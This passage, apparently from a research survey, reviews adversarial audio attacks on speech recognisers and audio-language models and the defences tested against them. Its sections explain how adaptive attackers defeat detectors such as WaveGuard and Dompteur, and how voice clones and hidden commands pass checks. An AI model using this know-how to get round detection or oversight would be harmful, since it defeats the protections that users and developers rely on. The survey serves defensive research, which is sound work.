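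An optimised search can find more failures than a fixed list of 20, because it can try values between those on the list and use each result to choose the next. The attacks on prosody needed more than 1,000 queries on average, so they may use settings that a random test would rarely include. Nobody seems to have compared random, worst-case and optimised changes of pitch or rhythm at the same level of naturalness.

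The evidence for added noise is better. Olivier and Raj tested recognisers on white noise as strong as the speech and on much quieter sounds computed to cause errors. The table gives the WER in percent for three sizes of Whisper and for a SpeechBrain model trained only on LibriSpeech, the source of the test recordings.

| Model | Unaltered speech | White noise, 0 dB SNR | Computed sound, 40 dB SNR | Computed sound, 35 dB SNR |
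|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

A computed adversarial sound with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude reduced Whisper large's accuracy about as much as white noise with the same amplitude as the speech. This 40-decibel difference is close to the 42 decibels that the simple linear calculation predicts for one second of audio, though the agreement may be a coincidence. If both sounds were 40 decibels below the speech, the difference in their effects would be much greater, because white noise that quiet should hardly affect any of these models.

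SpeechBrain and Whisper small were about equally accurate on unaltered speech and equally vulnerable to sounds computed to cause errors, but Whisper small was far more robust to white noise. A benchmark that tested only random noise would therefore make Whisper small look much safer than it is. The larger Whisper models, though, did better on both white noise and computed sounds, as in Speech Robust Bench.

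An average error rate over altered voices can help predict how many errors ordinary users will see, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could find a change that causes an error. Counting the sentences that fail at one or more of the benchmark's pitch and tempo settings would give a first estimate of the worst case without new recordings.

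## Defences and how far they hold

A recording that an attacker has optimised to fool a recogniser is often easier to disturb than ordinary speech. Defenders can therefore use some of the changes that cause everyday errors, such as resampling, compression or a slight change of speed, to detect attacks. But an attacker who can compute an attack on a recogniser can usually include the defence in the calculation. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence that has not been tested against one may offer little protection.

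### Transcribing a recording twice

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording before and after altering it, and flag it if the transcripts differ too much:

edit distance between C(x) and C(g(x)) / length of the longer transcript > t

Here x is the recording, g the alteration, C the recogniser's transcript and t the threshold. The edit distance is the number of characters that have to be changed, added or removed to turn one transcript into the other.

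In one example, the recogniser transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google". After the alteration, it transcribed the recording as "this is no place for you", which is what the speaker had said. Turning one transcript into the other takes 19 edits, and the longer one has 24 characters, so the score is 19/24, or 0.79. The transcript of an ordinary recording, "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", stayed the same after every alteration and scored 0. Losing one letter would have raised its score only to 1/47, or 0.02. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the attack and accept the ordinary recording.

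Attacks are brittle because the attacker's search settles on the quietest sound that works. If the recogniser gives the attacker's letter a probability of 51% and the spoken letter 49%, almost any disturbance could reverse their order. In clear speech, by contrast, the right letter might have a probability of 99%, supported by many frequencies and the surrounding sounds.

Hussain and colleagues tried five alterations: resampling to a lower rate and back, rounding the samples more coarsely, filtering, converting the sound to a mel-spectrogram and back, and linear predictive coding (LPC), an old method of compressing speech. Each classified at least 95% of recordings correctly on targeted attacks, including the sounds that Qin and colleagues designed to survive echoes. Accuracy was 83% to 92% on universal sounds, which garble the words without replacing them with a completely different sentence.

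Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, cut the recording instead of altering it. They transcribe the first half on its own and compare the result with the start of the full transcript. For an ordinary sentence beginning "then good bye said the rats", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an attacked recording that the recogniser transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", it gave "thes on adequate". Given one attacked and one ordinary recording picked at random, the test gives the attacked one the higher score about 93% of the time.

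### Attackers who know the test

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test. In one attack, they searched for a sound that would produce the right text both in the whole recording and in the first half. The attack worked fairly well when the attacker knew where the defender would cut the recording, but much less well when the defender cut at a random point. They concluded that the test resists adaptive attacks.

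*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that attackers can beat Yang and colleagues' test. The researchers doubted the earlier result because Yang and colleagues had set no limit on the loudness of the added sound, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. They used almost the same attack as Yang and colleagues, but designed the added sound to work for cuts at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording at once. Every attack produced the chosen text and passed the test, even when the recording was cut at random points. The typical peak of the added sound rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, or about 1 decibel.

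Hussain and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the defence. The attacker searched for an added sound that would make the recogniser write the chosen text both before and after the defence altered the recording. The table shows the peak level of the added sound relative to the speech, how often the altered recording still produced the attacker's exact text, and how accurately the detector told attacked from ordinary recordings, where 50% is no better than guessing.

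| Alteration | Added sound | Attacker's text survives (%) | Detector accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −44 dB | 72 | 50 |
| Coarser rounding | −37 dB | 81 | 50 |
| Resampling | −33 dB | 78 | 50 |
| Mel-spectrogram and back | −29 dB | 0 | 95.5 |
| LPC | −29 dB | 0 | 86 |
| Mel-spectrogram and back, louder attack | −15 dB | 31 | 50 |
| LPC, louder attack | −17 dB | 73 | 50 |

Without a defence, the attack needed a level of only −45 decibels. Filtering raised the required level by about 1 decibel, while the mel-spectrogram and LPC defences forced the attacker to add sound that anyone would hear. LPC keeps an estimate of the vocal tract's filter and replaces the source with noise, so a change survives only if it affects the speech sounds themselves. Rebuilding sound from a mel-spectrogram requires estimating the missing phase and fine detail, which disturbs the attacker's sound.

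These alterations may be much less useful against hidden voice commands. A command made by reversing short pieces of audio keeps roughly the same magnitudes, so a recogniser may well transcribe it the same way before and after a conversion that discards phase. Attacks that change prosody may also get past these defences, since they survive playback in a room better than added sounds do.

The good results for the mel-spectrogram and LPC come from an attack that the defence's own designers wrote, and a better attack might succeed with quieter added sound. For example, Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack on coarser rounding needed a level of about −9 decibels on Common Voice recordings, but Hussain and colleagues mostly defeated rounding four times as coarse with a level of −37 decibels.

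Tests on audio-language models are less encouraging. When Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to detect AudioHijack, resampling, rounding, filtering and LPC all did little better than chance, though the team had to compare output probabilities instead of transcripts and did not try the mel-spectrogram. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that compressing the sound with a neural network called EnCodec stopped almost all of its attacks, while noise reduction mostly failed. According to the paper, an attacker who knew about the compression could design around it. The search that produced the paper's attacks already included shifts in time, which made the attacks survive such shifts.

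An alteration can also block the attacker's text but still fail to recover what the speaker said. *IO-RAE* (2026) describes a privacy tool that adds removable noise to recordings so that recognisers can't transcribe them. Smoothing, filtering, rounding and MP3 compression interfered with its targeted attacks to varying degrees, but the recognisers still transcribed nearly every recording incorrectly.

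### Removing what people cannot hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that attacks will always exist and try to make them audible. Their software removes everything below the hearing thresholds used in audio compression, along with frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They train the recogniser Kaldi on the filtered speech. To remove more, they raise the thresholds by a fixed number of decibels.

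Filtering at the normal thresholds raised the WER on ordinary speech from 5.90% to 6.10%, and raising the thresholds by 14 decibels brought it to 7.83%. Removing only the high and low frequencies lowered the WER to 5.55%. An ordinary Kaldi model did much worse on filtered speech, with a WER of 8.74%, so it had learned to use sounds that people can't hear.

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked 50 recordings, knowing exactly how the filter worked, and tried to get them transcribed as "send secret financial report". They tried four search settings and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

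| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Normal thresholds | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Thresholds raised by 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Thresholds raised by 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Thresholds raised by 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Thresholds raised by 14 dB | 0 | None |

At the normal thresholds, Dompteur stopped no attacks and made them only slightly noisier. It became effective when it also removed sounds that people can hear. At speech-to-noise ratios below 0 decibels, the added sound is stronger than the speech, and a test with 355 listeners confirmed that attacks on Dompteur were easier to notice. The paper's headline result, an average of 24.33 decibels of extra noise, is the difference between the 12-decibel row and ordinary Kaldi with a hidden attack (8.71 decibels), so it is based on two successful attacks.

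Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, instead remove fast changes from the audio, on the theory that much of the added sound lies at high frequencies. They combine neighbouring samples and their squares so that the result varies as slowly as possible, and can also filter out frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. Their recogniser handles only spoken digits. In the table, a high WER against the attacker's text means the attack failed.

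| Processing | WER, ordinary speech (%) | WER against the attacker's text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| Filter | 0.80 | 44.3 |
| Slow features | 2.28 | 43.5 |
| Both | 2.21 | 94.1 |

The filter seems to give a lot of protection with no drawback, but Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested similar filters against an attacker who knew about them. When the filter kept only frequencies between 300 and 7,000 Hz, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded because the attacker put the added sound inside that range. Slow features may be more robust, but they nearly triple the error rate on ordinary digits.

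Another defence rebuilds the speech. AudioPure, listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), uses a diffusion model (a network that generates clean sound from noise). Wang and colleagues explain that it adds a little noise to the recording and then removes that noise, ideally along with the attacker's sound.

### Training on attacks and averaging over noise

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. It chooses the weights w that give the lowest loss ℓ on the correct transcripts y after an attacker has done the worst possible damage:

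minimise over w the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y), where the added sound δ stays below a size limit

In adversarial training, the developer has to run an attack on every training example. If the attack takes ten steps, each example needs about eleven calculations instead of one. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' figure of more than ten times the usual training time. They report that the method made one family of attacks less successful but also made the recogniser less accurate on ordinary speech.

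The protection also depends on which attacks the developer trained against. Liao and colleagues developed an attack that rebuilds speech instead of adding a sound to it, and tested it on recognisers protected by several kinds of defensive training. The attack stayed effective and raised the WER 36.2 points more than the leading earlier attack, so limits on added sound do not cover other kinds of change.

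Randomised smoothing uses random noise to make the defence unpredictable. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adds different noise to each of 16 copies of a recording, transcribes them all and combines the transcripts by a vote on each word. If most copies give "unlock" and a few give "a lock", the result is "unlock". More copies help slightly, but the voting time rises quickly, and using more than about 50 is impractical.

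The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per sample, and the recogniser keeps its WER below some limit on a share p of noisy copies. By the standard formula for such guarantees, it will still do so more than half the time after an attack, provided that

√(Σδᵢ²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 99%, the right-hand side is 2.33σ. But the same measure of the defender's noise over one second of audio is σ√16,000, or about 126σ. The guarantee therefore covers only sounds about 35 decibels quieter than the noise the defender adds. If that noise is already 20 decibels below the speech, the attack has to be 55 decibels below it, quieter than most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Smoothing may stop louder attacks in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

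### Detecting unnatural or replayed sound

In their 2016 work on hidden voice commands, Carlini and colleagues tried a simpler defence that deletes some of the audio samples at random before recognition. Keeping 92% of the samples lowered the share of hidden commands that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point. Nearly two-thirds of the commands that had worked therefore still did at this setting, although the paper describes such filters as effectively eliminating hidden commands. Keeping only 80% of the samples left 7.5% of hidden commands working, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by more than 14 points.

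Carlini and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish hidden commands from normal speech using statistical features of the sound. It detected 99.8% of hidden commands made by the same black-box method as those in its training data, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of normal recordings. It detected only 69.3% of white-box commands, which were not in its training data. They did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might succeed.

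Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. A million ordinary commands would produce about 2,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 hidden commands, the classifier would detect nearly all of them, but about 95% of its alarms would be false. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected every 25 days on average.

Other detectors look for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues describe systems that compare the spectrum with that of live speech, use several microphones to work out how the sound spreads, or send out ultrasound to detect a moving mouth. These could stop a cloned voice or a replayed command, even though the recogniser transcribes both correctly. They don't help when the attacker submits an audio file, and they may reject people who can't speak and use a speech synthesiser with their devices.

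### Ordinary voices that look like attacks

Most published tests measure false alarms on typical adult speech. Carlini and colleagues also tested their classifier on 569 recordings of English in many accents, and it wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, four times the rate on the original recordings. At that rate, a million commands would produce 8,000 false alarms. There seem to be no comparable figures for children, fast talkers or people with speech impairments.

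Transform-and-compare tests are a particular concern for these speakers because the tests assume that the transcript of ordinary speech stays the same when the audio is altered. A recogniser that already has low confidence in a child's words may well transcribe them differently after resampling, and the test could then mistake the child's speech for an attack. A test that changes the tempo could also mistake one of Whisper's repetition loops for an attack. Comparing the transcripts of several recognisers, another defence that *Safety in Embodied AI* lists, has the same problem when the recognisers make different mistakes.

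Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Setting a threshold for each user might help, but new users and guests would have no history to base it on. At a minimum, developers should report false alarms separately for these groups, since a low average can hide regular rejections of one household member's commands.

Training a recogniser to tolerate more voices could make transform-and-compare tests fairer, because transcripts of unusual speech would change less when the audio is transformed. It might also make attacks more likely to survive the transform, and therefore harder to detect. Nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same recogniser.

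### Limiting what a command can do

Some attacks, such as the backdoor triggered by Judi Dench's natural voice, can't be detected in the recording. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that no dedicated defence exists for backdoors in speech recognisers, but developers can limit the damage by restricting the actions a false transcript can cause.

The simplest defence is to have the device beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues calculated that cancelling a beep with an opposite sound would be nearly impossible. However, an attacker could cover the beep with a loud noise, and people soon learn to ignore routine alerts. A notification also comes too late if the command has already sent a payment.

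Asking the user to confirm a command is safer, but the answer has to be hard to forge. An attacker can hide a spoken "yes" as easily as the command itself. Carlini and colleagues considered audio puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but Google's recogniser perfectly solved more than two-thirds of those from Google's own reCaptcha. A tap on a phone's screen doesn't pass through the recogniser, so no sound can imitate it. But requiring a tap removes much of the convenience of a voice assistant, and some people use one because they can't easily see or touch a screen.

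Checking the speaker's voice helps against strangers, though how much depends on the product. In 2023 Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers. All the cloning methods they tried fooled SpeechBrain, an open-source system. Clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, and at least half of the better clones, made from many recordings, also failed to wake them. Amazon's Alexa checked the voice only for some sensitive actions, such as purchases and email. Cloning has improved since then, so these results probably overstate the protection today. Voice checks also don't work for a public kiosk that has no earlier recording of the user.

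Restricting an assistant's permissions can limit the harm from an attack even if nothing detects it. An assistant that can read a calendar but can't send email can't pass the entries to a stranger, whatever it hears. If it needs both abilities, it can ask the user for confirmation before using them together, as Voxtral Mini often did under AudioHijack. But an attack can influence whether the model asks, so confirmation is more reliable if the software that sends the email requires it every time.
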